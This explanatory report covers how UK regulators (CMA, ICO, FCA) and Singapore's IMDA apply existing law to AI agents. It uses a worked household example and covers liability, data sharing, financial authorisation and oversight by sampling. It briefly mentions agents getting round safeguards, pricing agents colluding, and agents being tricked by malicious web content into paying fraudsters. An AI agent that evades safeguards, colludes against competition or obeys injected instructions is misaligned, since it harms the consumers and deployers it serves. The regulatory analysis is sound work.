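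By the autumn, large companies were preparing to launch personal agents in the UK, and the regulators became more direct. On 30 October they published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to these products and how the four regulators would work together. The relevant laws covered competition, consumer protection, data protection, online safety, financial services, payments and cyber security, according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, an article on the company's news site. The regulators also repeated that an agent's autonomy does not reduce its deployer's responsibility.

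Seventeen days later the heads of the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, the culture and business secretaries and the Minister for AI (DRCF, 2026). This time they complained that, although some firms had come to them early, the industry's engagement had "not been consistently early or open". They also said they would not hesitate to use their powers.

KBY Technologies pieced together the letter's expectations from two published summaries. Before launch, a firm must meet its legal obligations, including checking whether its service needs authorisation or registration. It must also assess the risks and put safeguards in place. The regulators named three risks in particular:

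- fraud and scams;
- sharing of personal data in ways that users would not expect;
- misleading recommendations, decisions or information.

Users must stay in control and understand the risks specific to agents. An agent must not undermine the resilience of the systems it connects to. When a firm changes its product, it must assess the new version against the same requirements.

The regulators also addressed companies that make commercial deals with agent developers, particularly banks and telecoms firms. These partners should approach the regulators early too, and they keep all their duties to customers who act through an agent. A broadband provider, for example, must give customers a contract summary before they are bound by the contract, even if an agent places the order. It is less clear whether sending the summary to the agent would be enough, since the customer might never read it.

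Since March, the regulators had come to expect firms to approach them before launch and had become willing to publicly criticise those that didn't. The letter contained no new rules, and the law it relied on had hardly changed in that time. Tom Loosemore, a former deputy director of the Government Digital Service, read the letter as a warning to all the big technology companies (Loosemore 2026, in *Latest Agentic Score*).

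The first large test came eight days after the letter, on 24 November, when Meta launched Muse in the UK. Muse was the first agent product from a Big Tech company there, according to Clifton's *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (2026). The CMA and the ICO both published statements that day. The FCA set out its own expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) and, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026), warned that calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a company from financial rules.

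### What the CMA expects

In its March guidance, the CMA compares an agent to an employee. A business is as responsible for what its agent does as for what its staff do, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The home-repair company therefore cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software firm that built its boiler agent. It can recover money from that firm if their contract allows, but *When AI Acts*, an article from SCL, a society of technology lawyers, notes that a contract does not remove the company's own liability to regulators.

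The CMA advises businesses to test an agent before launch and to make sure that its data and instructions reflect customers' legal rights and contract terms. Businesses should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 50 of the AI Act, which generally requires that people be told unless it is obvious.

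Once the agent is running, the CMA wants "a human in the loop", but its guidance describes looser oversight than the approval of each decision that the phrase often means. In its refund example, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the agent's exchanges with customers and checks that its decisions reflect the nature of each request, the time limits and the amounts due. The CMA does not specify how often, so a company could plausibly comply by reviewing a sample every week, although the agent might misinform several hundred people between reviews.

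The requirement to correct problems quickly partly makes up for this. If an agent keeps applying the wrong returns policy, the business should promptly change the agent's instructions or workflow, and speed matters most when the agent reaches many people or vulnerable customers. The guidance barely covers customers who have already received a wrong answer. A careful business would search the logs and contact them, since the CMA warns that the business may otherwise have to compensate them.

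That guidance was mainly for businesses that use agents to serve their customers. A personal agent such as Muse works for the consumer, so the CMA's statement on Muse's launch covered the relationship between the consumer and the agent's supplier. The CMA (2026) expects suppliers to explain an agent's risks and limitations at sign-up, and to give users the right information when they need it. Users should understand the possible consequences of giving the agent more access or autonomy, and be able to change those settings easily. The terms must also match the marketing and contain no surprises for consumers about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

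Ashurst describes a more demanding example from a CMA policy paper, in which a shopping and finance agent negotiates offers, switches providers and buys things. The safeguards include a mandatory confirmation step, or approval trigger. In the Muse statement, the CMA advised consumers to check which actions need their approval and suggested that some people might start slowly and give the agent more freedom later, but it did not make confirmation a general rule.

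### The ICO and automated decisions

The ICO takes a similar position on responsibility. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). By then the ICO had contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards, according to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026).

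Under UK data protection law, most duties belong to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Heaton, a technology adviser, tells businesses that they, not the company that built their AI tool, are generally the controller. That is right for the home-repair company's boiler agent, but less helpful for a personal agent, whose user is a private individual with no such duties when running their own household. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold made Meta responsible for ensuring that its product complies. Users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Including the wider public matters because an agent that reads its user's messages also handles data about the people who sent them.

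Until February 2026, the UK regulated automated decisions under its own copy of the GDPR's Article 22, with the same three exceptions for contract, legal authorisation and consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using data, provided they tell people about the decision and offer safeguards like those in the EU rule, including human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

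The new law applies to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement" that have legal or similarly significant effects. As in the EU, a token check by a recruiter would not count as meaningful involvement. But the UK and EU rules on automated decisions, once identical, now differ. If the home-repair company used its recruitment agent in both London and Paris, the applicant in Paris could object that none of the three exceptions justified automating the decision, while the one in London would mostly have to rely on the safeguards that apply after the decision.

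The ICO has not finished explaining how the new law applies to agents. According to Shadow AI Watch, it opened a consultation on draft guidance about automated decisions on 31 March. Its November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A separate call for evidence on agents closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the call's six themes included security, logging and who counts as the controller, and that the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

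A statutory code carries more weight than guidance but less than legislation. A company does not break the law just by departing from the code, but courts and the ICO must take it into account where relevant. Until the code exists, companies have only general principles for deciding how detailed an agent's logs should be.

### A wrong answer about a refund

Suppose the home-repair company sells the boiler fan itself, and the householder discovers within a week that it doesn't fit. When they ask the agent for a refund, it wrongly replies that customers cannot return a part once they have opened the box. Someone who buys goods online can usually cancel for any reason within 14 days of delivery, even after opening the box. The agent also sends the householder's name, address and boiler history to a firm that sells home insurance, although the company's privacy notice does not mention such sharing.

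The table assumes that the company has a worldwide turnover of £200 million.

| Regulator | What it could act on | Main law | Maximum fine for this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | The false statement about refunds | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | £20 million (10% of turnover) |
| ICO | The undisclosed sharing of data | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | £17.5 million (the higher of that sum and 4% of turnover) |
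| FCA | Nothing, unless the agent provides a regulated financial service | Financial services and payments law | No fixed limit |
| Ofcom | Probably nothing | Online Safety Act 2023 | £20 million (the higher of £18 million and 10% of revenue), if the Act applied |

The CMA would ask whether the statement was likely to mislead an average consumer into making a different decision, such as keeping the fan. It would not need to prove intent. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to investigate, order redress and impose fines without going to court first, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It uses these powers when a practice harms consumers collectively, so one bad answer would be unlikely to lead to a fine. But an agent with a faulty instruction gives the same answer to everyone who asks, so a single mistake can become a widespread practice within days.

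The ICO would look at the data transfer separately. The company needed a legal ground for sharing the data and had to tell the householder who would receive it. The ICO could order the company to stop sharing the data, with or without a fine. The new rules on automated decisions probably would not apply to the refusal, because losing the price of a fan is unlikely to count as a "significant" effect. They would be more likely to apply if an agent cancelled the household's boiler cover in January.

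Ofcom has treated AI tools that search several websites as search services since 2024, so a shopping agent could fall within the Online Safety Act. The Act's duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children, so they would not help the householder get a refund. The regulators would not normally settle the dispute either. The householder still has the right to a refund, whatever the agent told them, but may have to enforce it in the small claims court.

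If the householder instead asks a personal agent such as Muse, and it misreads an accurate returns policy on the home-repair company's website, the company has misled nobody. The CMA would then look at how the agent's supplier had described the product and its limitations. The supplier's terms would also matter. Meta accepts responsibility for more of Muse's mistakes in its UK terms than in its US terms, according to *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent exposes it to more* (Bambridge, 2026).

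### How well existing law works

Supporters of the UK approach can point to the Muse launch. The CMA held talks with Meta for several weeks beforehand, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. This required neither new legislation nor a decision on whether Muse met a legal definition of an agent. The EU's high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027, but comparing the UK approach with those rules alone overstates the UK's advantage, because EU consumer law and the GDPR already apply to agents.

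It is also hard to tell how much the CMA's intervention achieved. Its statement does not list the changes to the terms, and UK consumer law has long limited how far a business can exclude its liability. Some of the difference Bambridge found might have existed without the talks. Still, the intervention is evidence that older law can change how a company offers an agent, and a set of principles alone could not provide that evidence.

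The approach depends heavily on companies contacting regulators voluntarily. Consumer law and data protection law do not generally require a regulator's approval before launch, so a developer can release its agent without telling regulators and wait for a complaint. This helps explain why the four regulators objected so publicly to late engagement. Meta has agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, but the scheme is voluntary, and the next developer may refuse one. In financial services, however, a firm may need authorisation before it starts.

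The regulators have identified problems that existing law handles badly. In the March paper, the DRCF members recognised that an agent can trigger duties under several regimes at once and that responsibility may be split among several firms. Sector regulators can coordinate, but each can enforce only its own part of the law. The ICO's question about who counts as the controller also concerns split responsibility. If a personal agent books a plumber through a marketplace's agent, three or four companies may influence what happens to the customer's address.

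Competition law has a different weakness. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* recounts a warning from CMA researchers about "agentic collusion", in which pricing agents weaken competition between the businesses that use them. The law prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct between competitors, but it is harder to apply if each agent independently learns that cutting prices is unprofitable, without any person agreeing to anything. The researchers also worried that people would delegate purchases in ways they could no longer easily scrutinise. Better disclosure at sign-up does little about that, because people delegate purchases to avoid having to monitor them.

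Flexible law is easier for Parliament to maintain than for small businesses to follow. Firms told the DRCF that UK data protection rules take a long time to navigate, and that startups and sole traders in particular need clearer guidance. A large developer can hold weeks of talks with four regulators, but a company with ten employees has to work out from general principles how the law applies to its agent.

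Lawyers have also found gaps. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* raises the question of whether an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense, since software has no legal personality. The answer could determine whether the householder is bound by a purchase they never approved. *AI shopping agents*, which the law firm CMS wrote before such products reached UK consumers, called the application of consumer law to them "uncertain and untested". The CMA has since made clear that consumer law applies, but a court may still have to decide how that law divides responsibility among a retailer, an agent's supplier and the consumer.

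The four regulators' work also leaves out most public services. Loosemore complains that no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. An agent could soon fill in a benefit claim as easily as it orders a product, and a mistake in the claim might leave a household without its income.

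## The UK Financial Conduct Authority's expectations for agents

Some financial activities are illegal in the UK without FCA authorisation, whether a person or software carries them out. Authorised firms must also follow the FCA's rules on how they treat customers, so the FCA has more control over a lender's agent than the CMA has over a shop's.

The FCA's general approach to AI is to rely on its existing rules and flexible principles, and it promises no extra AI regulations. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published on the government's website, also favours existing rules over a new regime. According to the plan, regulators already offer firms plenty of support, but firms struggle to find and apply it.

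Suppose the household's boiler can't be repaired and a new one costs £3,000, so the home-repair company's agent offers to find a loan. Introducing a customer to a lender is credit broking, which usually requires FCA authorisation, so a company that previously sold only parts and repairs may now need it.

### The FCA's main tools

The FCA relies mainly on four sets of rules, which Mills (2026) assessed for the FCA's board in *AI and the future of retail financial services*.

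The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The Duty covers product design, price and value, customers' understanding, and support after the sale. If the home-repair company's agent steered every household to the lender that paid the highest commission, the company could breach the Duty even if every document were accurate. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it.

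The Senior Managers Regime makes named people answer for parts of a firm. The FCA approves them, and a formal statement lists each person's responsibilities. The FCA can fine or ban a manager for a breach in their area if it proves that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Mills thinks this personal liability could matter in a technological race, because a firm chasing growth might treat its own fines as a business cost.

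Operational resilience rules require banks, insurers, payment firms and some other large firms to prepare for disruptions. Each firm must identify the services whose failure could cause intolerable harm, set a limit on how long each can be disrupted, and test whether it can stay within that limit. A lender that ran all its loan applications through one AI supplier would need a plan in case that supplier failed. The Treasury can also put the most important suppliers under direct supervision as "critical third parties".

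The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary around activities that need authorisation. It depends on what a business does, so the same test applies to a bank, a technology company or, in Mills's example, a dentist. An activity falls inside the perimeter only if it involves a specified financial product and the business carries it out commercially and with some regularity. Carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Parliament and the Treasury set the boundary, and the FCA can only recommend changes.

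### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Firms, consumer groups and others could comment between 26 January and 24 February, and the FCA published the final report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), on 6 July. It draws on 140 written submissions, focus groups, a comparison of other countries, and Yonder Consulting's April online survey of 5,026 people with a current or savings account.

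Of the 92% of respondents who managed their own finances, such as by budgeting or paying bills, 16% used AI to help. One in five of these AI users had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements. Of all respondents, 13% would give AI live access to their financial data, and 20% were likely to use AI that acted on its own within goals they had set. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and many did not realise that they would have no formal route to redress.

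The 20% figure is a weak forecast because respondents were reacting to descriptions of future products. The uploaded bank statements are better evidence since they reflect what people have already done.

Mills concludes that the regulatory framework "remains sound" and does not need replacing. That conclusion depends on how much people still decide for themselves. Mills describes five levels of autonomy, in which the person's role moves from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. At the first level, AI might summarise the terms of a loan. At the fourth, it prepares the application and a person signs it off. At the fifth, it acts continuously within preset limits while a person monitors the results.

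The DRCF paper, which the FCA helped write only months earlier, also has five levels but uses some of the same words differently. Its "operator" and "collaborator" are software at the third and fourth levels, whereas in Mills's scheme they are people at the first and second. A firm telling the FCA it has a "collaborator" system would need to explain which scale it means.

The table condenses Mills's assessment. It treats the boundary between advice and guidance separately from the rest of the perimeter.

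| Rules | Levels 1–3: a person decides | Level 4: a person approves | Level 5: a person monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Work well | Oversight becomes harder | Firms struggle to prove meaningful human control |
| Consumer Duty | Works well | Consent and understanding become harder to prove | One consent may not cover continuous decisions |
| Operational resilience | Firms depend on the same few suppliers | One failure can disrupt several firms | Failures can spread quickly across markets |
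| Regulatory perimeter | Strain starts at level 2 | Unregulated tools influence financial decisions | The rules may miss the companies with the most influence |
| Advice boundary | Blurs at level 3 | Continuous recommendations resemble regulated advice | The boundary may no longer match how people make decisions |

Every set of rules is under strain by the fifth level, so "remains sound" applies mainly to finance in which people still make the decisions. Mills gives several reasons for this strain. When a customer sets limits in advance, their consent has to cover thousands of small decisions they never see. They may lose money before they notice a problem, and when they complain, the firm may be unable to work out which model, supplier or agent caused the loss. The law firm Freshfields (2026) also reads the Review as finding that existing rules come under more pressure as AI becomes more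 autonomous.

The headline finding also warrants caution because Mills helped to build the Consumer Duty, and firms that have already paid to comply with the current rules have little reason to ask for new ones. In their submissions, consumer advisers and advocacy groups reported several cases of people who had made poor financial decisions after relying on inaccurate or incomplete AI output.

Mills is most worried about risks that no single firm can see. If many lenders use the same model and its supplier updates it, each lender might notice only a slight change in approvals, while across the market thousands of similar applicants lose access to credit. Similarly, if enough consumers' agents kept moving savings to the best interest rate, banks could no longer count on customers leaving their money where it is. This risk is still theoretical, but the FCA would struggle to detect it by inspecting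 firms one at a time.

The Review makes seven recommendations:

1. **Secure and adapt the perimeter.** The FCA should study how people use general-purpose AI models for their finances, then decide whether to change its guidance or ask the government to move the boundary. In the longer term it should seek stronger powers over companies outside the perimeter.
2. **Strengthen coordination.** UK authorities and their foreign counterparts should agree how to respond if an AI failure affects many firms at once.
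3. **Monitor the move to autonomous models.** As firms delegate more, the FCA should explain how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply.
4. **Expand the AI Lab,** which helps firms to test products, so that the FCA can assess models without relying on developers' own evaluations.
5. **Lay the foundations for agentic finance,** including ways to identify an agent, verify its authority and settle who is liable.
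6. **Build AI-enabled supervision** that looks for problems across firms, while people keep the power to decide.
7. **Develop a free public-interest AI service** to help people with matters such as debt, pensions and savings.

Each recommendation only asks the FCA to "consider" acting, and the FCA's board and executives decide what to adopt. The law firm A&O Shearman is firmer in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, telling clients that the FCA "will" review the perimeter within three to six months. The FCA has moved quickly on the sixth recommendation. In October it announced plans to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes earlier, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

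### How firms were using agents in October 2026

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth official survey of AI in the sector, came out on 26 October. The Bank ran it jointly with the FCA. In the table, the overall share of firms using AI comes from Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026), and the other figures come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times*'s coverage.

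| What firms reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They use AI | 86% |
| They have deployed AI agents | 80% |
| They give agents a high degree of autonomy | 2% |
| They expect agents to execute trades within a year | Under 10% |
| They understand third-party AI systems in depth | 24% |
| They rely mainly on suppliers' assurances about those systems | 81% |

The sample is small, and the answers are self-reported. About 100 regulated firms completed the whole questionnaire, so 2% represents roughly two firms. Some of the 80% may also be using the word "agent" loosely. Mills complains that companies now apply "agentic" even to old rules-based workflows with little autonomy. Still, the gap between 80% and 2% is too wide for these problems to explain. It also fits the practice of large financial companies such as JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which do not let AI make trading decisions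 by itself.

These figures support the FCA's decision not to rush into new rules, because few firms have reached the level at which Mills expects the existing ones to work less well. The supplier figures are more worrying. Third parties provide 53% of the AI systems that matter most to firms, a figure also reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Keeping a person in charge of every decision does not prevent a firm from losing its service when a supplier fails.

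The survey covered firms' own systems, however, and consumers' agents may become autonomous sooner. A customer may buy a personal agent that moves money unsupervised, even if the bank refuses to let its own software do so.

### What a regulated firm must be able to show

The FCA published its expectations for agents on 24 November 2026, after the four regulators' joint statement of 30 October. The expectations cover regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a regulated firm must show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and which controls those risks require, both in real time and under stress.

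On the first point, the lender behind the boiler loan would need to know whether its agent can reject an application or only prepare a file for an employee. To assess risk, it would need to know how often the agent misreads a payslip and which applicants suffer when it does. Its controls might include a limit on the size of loan the agent can approve and a way to switch the agent off. To plan for stress, it would need to know what happens if applications rise tenfold in a day or the model's supplier has an outage. The FCA leaves firms to choose the specific controls.

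Responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers, even if another company supplies the agent. Yet most firms in the survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances. A firm that cannot explain a system it bought will struggle to show that it understands the system's autonomy and risks. It could ask for test results and the right to inspect the supplier, but a small broker has little power to insist on either.

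The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on 1 December, gives more practical detail. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, contact with industry and AI Lab. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that, in setting out these examples, the FCA said agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

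Examples of this kind and the November expectations show how the FCA interprets firms' existing duties. The examples are not rules and the expectations created no new offences, but a firm that ignores them takes a risk. Lawyers expect supervisors and enforcement staff to act on AI failings that the FCA found at more than 200 companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

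### When a customer sends an agent

The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers' agents. Suppose the householder decides against a loan and tells a personal agent to pay an installer £3,000 from a savings account. The bank receives an instruction from software that it neither built nor chose. Albu lists what firms should work out in advance:

- how to establish that they are dealing with an agent;
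- which consents the customer has given;
- what the agent is allowed to do;
- how the customer can get help if something goes wrong.

Firms should then consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by accepting. The FCA does not require them to accept or refuse. Cautious banks can therefore wait, but the householder's agent may work with one bank and not another. A bank with its own agent would also have a commercial reason to refuse a rival's agent.

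According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), separate FCA guidance for consumers describes several ways to delegate to an agent, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent operate within preset limits. The FCA also encourages people to check what protection they have if a transaction goes wrong and to think about the personal and financial information they disclose.

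Preset limits don't settle every dispute. UK payment law generally requires a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. If the householder set a limit of £3,000 and the agent paid £3,400, the householder could argue that the payment was unauthorised. If the agent paid an incompetent installer £2,900, which is within the limit, the householder would probably have to seek compensation from the installer or the agent's supplier. The case is harder if a fraudster tricks the agent into paying a fake installer, because the householder authorised the agent but never saw the payment.

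The Mills Review finds that existing payment frameworks assume a person approves the payment. It proposes a digital mandate that identifies the agent, links it to a customer, and states what it may do. The customer could revoke the mandate, and the bank could check the agent's instructions against it and keep a record for any later complaint.

Mills considers four ways to develop such standards: a dedicated protocol for finance, the UK's existing work on open finance, an international agreement, and a protocol for the whole economy. The Review recommends open finance, a programme to extend the secure sharing of bank account data to products such as pensions and insurance. This would help the standards reach many firms, but Mills accepts that agents may spread before open finance matures. A UK-only standard would also be of limited use to a company selling the same agent in several countries,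 which is partly why Mills wants the FCA to work with regulators abroad on compatible standards.

### When a technology company needs authorisation

A technology company has to check what its agent does, because the FCA lists five activities that may require authorisation. The table gives examples of these activities for the household.

| Activity | What the householder's agent might do |
|---|---|
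| Payment services | Start a transfer from the householder's bank account |
| Financial promotions | Encourage the householder to take out a particular loan |
| Authorised information services | Collect balances from several banks and display them together |
| Credit broking or intermediation | Pass the householder's details to a lender |
| Financial advice | Recommend a pension fund to suit the householder's circumstances |

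The third name is Albu's wording and probably refers to account information services, the term used in UK payment law. Whether an agent needs authorisation for any of these activities depends on details such as who holds the money and whether another authorised company carries out the regulated part. An agent that only fills in card details on a shop's checkout page raises different questions from one with direct access to a bank account.

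*UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) suggests that builders may need a licence once an agent goes from giving information to acting. That is a useful rule of thumb for payments and loans, but advice can need authorisation even if the customer carries out every later step.

The FCA also warns that some agents will need authorisation immediately and others may need it later. An app that explains loans in January might compare them in March and submit applications in June, all through software updates. Its developer would have to repeat the legal assessment each time, and the FCA plans to keep assessing products as they change. Under the FCA's approach, calling a product an information tool makes little difference if it arranges loans, whereas the EU AI Act's risk classes depend heavily on the purpose a provider declares.

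### Decisions too numerous to review

The Senior Managers Regime depends on a person being able to prevent breaches. If a bank's agent handled 50,000 customer requests a day, checking each one for two minutes would take about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 employees working eight-hour days. The bank would lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

A manager could instead have staff check a random sample of 300 requests a day. If a fault affected 1% of requests, a day's sample would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one faulty case. If it affected one request in a thousand, the chance would be 26%. A week of sampling would raise that to 88%, but by then the agent would have mishandled about 350 requests. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every fault they see.

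Sampling therefore takes longer to catch rare faults than common ones. A sensible manager would add automatic checks on every request, lower limits for new functions, and closer review of decisions affecting vulnerable customers. Neither these measures nor the law requires the manager to see every decision. Senior managers at large banks already answer for thousands of employees and for automated credit scores that nobody checks individually.

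That precedent makes the regime more workable than one might expect from the number of decisions involved. A manager can be held to account for how the bank tested the agent, what it was allowed to do, and how soon someone noticed a problem. The comparison with employees has limits, though, because an agent's mistake reaches far more customers than a clerk's. The supplier may also change the underlying model without the manager knowing exactly what changed.

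The FCA also has to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps, which can be harder when the AI system is opaque. Mills warns that the regulator may be unable to identify a person responsible for what an AI system does. If the FCA let managers rely on suppliers' assurances without testing them, a manager who asked few questions could be safer than one who investigated and found a fault. The FCA could prevent this by treating the lack of testing as itself a failure to take reasonable steps.

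So far the FCA has mainly restated that managers remain responsible. Its executive Jessica Rusu took that position in December 2025, when The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that British banks were ahead of European rivals in customer-facing trials. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, asked for targeted clarification of how the senior manager rules and the Consumer Duty apply to AI. An industry comment in Retail Banker International argued that the Duty is under strain because outcomes become harder to demonstrate as AI makes more decisions, and that the FCA now needs to help firms meet it.

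Mills agrees that guidance on reasonable steps would help. But a detailed checklist could become outdated within months, and managers might complete it without thinking about their own agent. The FCA could partly avoid these problems by publishing worked examples of what a manager should have tested, logged and questioned, and updating the examples after real failures.

### When an assistant's output becomes advice

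Regulated advice generally means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, while guidance provides information or narrows the options. An explanation of what an investment fund is counts as information, and a table of five funds and their charges probably does too. If the assistant recommends selling a particular fund to pay for the boiler because of the householder's income and retirement plans, it has made a personal recommendation.

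Many conversations fall between these examples. An assistant may remember the householder's salary from March and their worries about debt from June, then use both to choose which three funds to mention in November. The reply could look like a neutral list to anyone who had not read the earlier conversations. The FCA acknowledges that personalised context makes the legal questions more complex. It warns that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

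The FCA expects AI providers to give clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and advice, and to back them with operational safeguards. Disclaimers may stop some people from relying on a poor answer, but they are unlikely to change the legal position of an assistant that then recommends a particular fund, because whether regulation applies depends on what the assistant does.

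The FCA lets authorised firms offer "targeted support", which means making recommendations to groups of customers with similar characteristics, but firms that make fully personal recommendations must follow the stricter rules on advice. A general-purpose assistant can tailor its answer to one person, and its developer may have no equivalent duties, which authorised firms consider unfair. If the assistant's answer is wrong, the user may have a claim under consumer law but usually cannot take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

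The FCA could bring more AI assistants inside the regulatory perimeter or allow authorised firms to give more personal help. Extending the perimeter would improve protection, but it might lead developers to block financial questions altogether. Many people could then lose a source of help, since only about 9% use traditional financial advice. Looser rules would be fairer to authorised firms but would not better protect users of general-purpose assistants. Mills recommends examining the perimeter first and reconsidering the limits on targeted support later, if AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors. This order makes sense because errors in pensions and debt can be very expensive.

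UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, found that liability and definitions for agents were unclear but warned the FCA against premature rules. It wanted any intervention to address specific points of uncertainty. The advice boundary is one such point, and waiting to clarify it harms people who already trust a chatbot with their savings.

The FCA plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, where firms, technology providers and policymakers will work on how agents fit into the market. It had not set a date when it announced the event. Mills wanted the perimeter review finished within three to six months of the July report, or by 6 January 2027 at the latest. Business Quarter reports that, in the meantime, the FCA is directing developers to its innovation and pre-application services, where they can ask about their product before launch.

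## Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI

Like the UK, Singapore has no general AI law and relies mainly on existing legislation. The UK's regulators have each explained how their own laws apply to agents, whereas Singapore's government has put its advice to deployers into one detailed document, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that want to deploy agents responsibly.

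The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital industry, wrote the framework for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. The framework's four parts cover limiting risks beforehand, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents by common features, such as planning and acting over several steps towards a user's goal, because experts have not agreed on a strict definition. Under the framework, a system with only one agent can be "agentic", so the boiler agent qualifies, although it would not fit the European Commission's description.

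IMDA also separates what an agent can do from how much it decides for itself. An agent that plans its own searches but can only read files has a lot of autonomy and little power, while a payment program that follows a fixed script has a lot of power and little autonomy. This answers part of Osmond and Jego's objection to "levels" of autonomy, because tools and permissions are assessed separately.

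### What the May revision changed

IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again on 5 June. The four parts stayed the same. The largest addition was 15 case studies, nearly all about named companies and public agencies.

The revision also added advice to consider how complex a system is and how much of it an outside supplier controls. Companies should now also watch for failures that arise only when agents interact, such as the agentic collusion that the CMA's researchers warned about. IMDA expanded its advice on automation bias, on choosing between types of control, and on reviewing changes to an agent after launch. It also warned that staff may forget how to do work that agents have taken over.

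### Limiting risks before launch

A company should first ask whether the task suits an agent, since ordinary software with fixed rules may do it better. IMDA lists factors that make an error more harmful, including access to sensitive data, the power to change records, and actions that are hard to undo. Other factors make an error more likely, such as a complicated task or exposure to untrusted websites. Exposure is a risk for the boiler agent, because it reads web pages that anyone could have written and can then spend money.

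The next step is to restrict the agent. The company should give it only the tools and data it needs, have it follow a set procedure where one exists, and run it in an isolated environment for risky work such as executing code. The company also needs a way to take the agent offline. IMDA prefers limits the model cannot override, such as blocking a tool rather than instructing the agent not to use it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives providers the same advice.

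Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, applies this to its payroll agent. Each month the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum amounts for expense claims and the bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives salary figures or bank details, so a malicious instruction cannot make it reveal them.

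IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. It also recommends a central register of all agents and their permissions, and says an agent acting for an employee should have no more access than that employee. IMDA admits that current identity systems don't work well for agents that serve several people or create other agents, so this advice is partly provisional.

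Some risk will remain, and the company decides for itself whether that risk is tolerable. No authority has to approve the decision.

Dayos, a business automation company, is a case study in such an assessment. It built an agent to handle its internal IT requests and scored each type of request on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could reverse the error, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

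| Type of request | Share of requests | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | 60% | Proposes a solution, adjusts it and completes the request | The user confirms, and a reviewer later audits a sample |
| Accounting updates, faulty data mappings, failed connections between systems | 30% | Finds the probable cause and drafts a fix | An engineer approves the fix before anything runs |
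| Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | 10% | Nothing | Staff do all the work |

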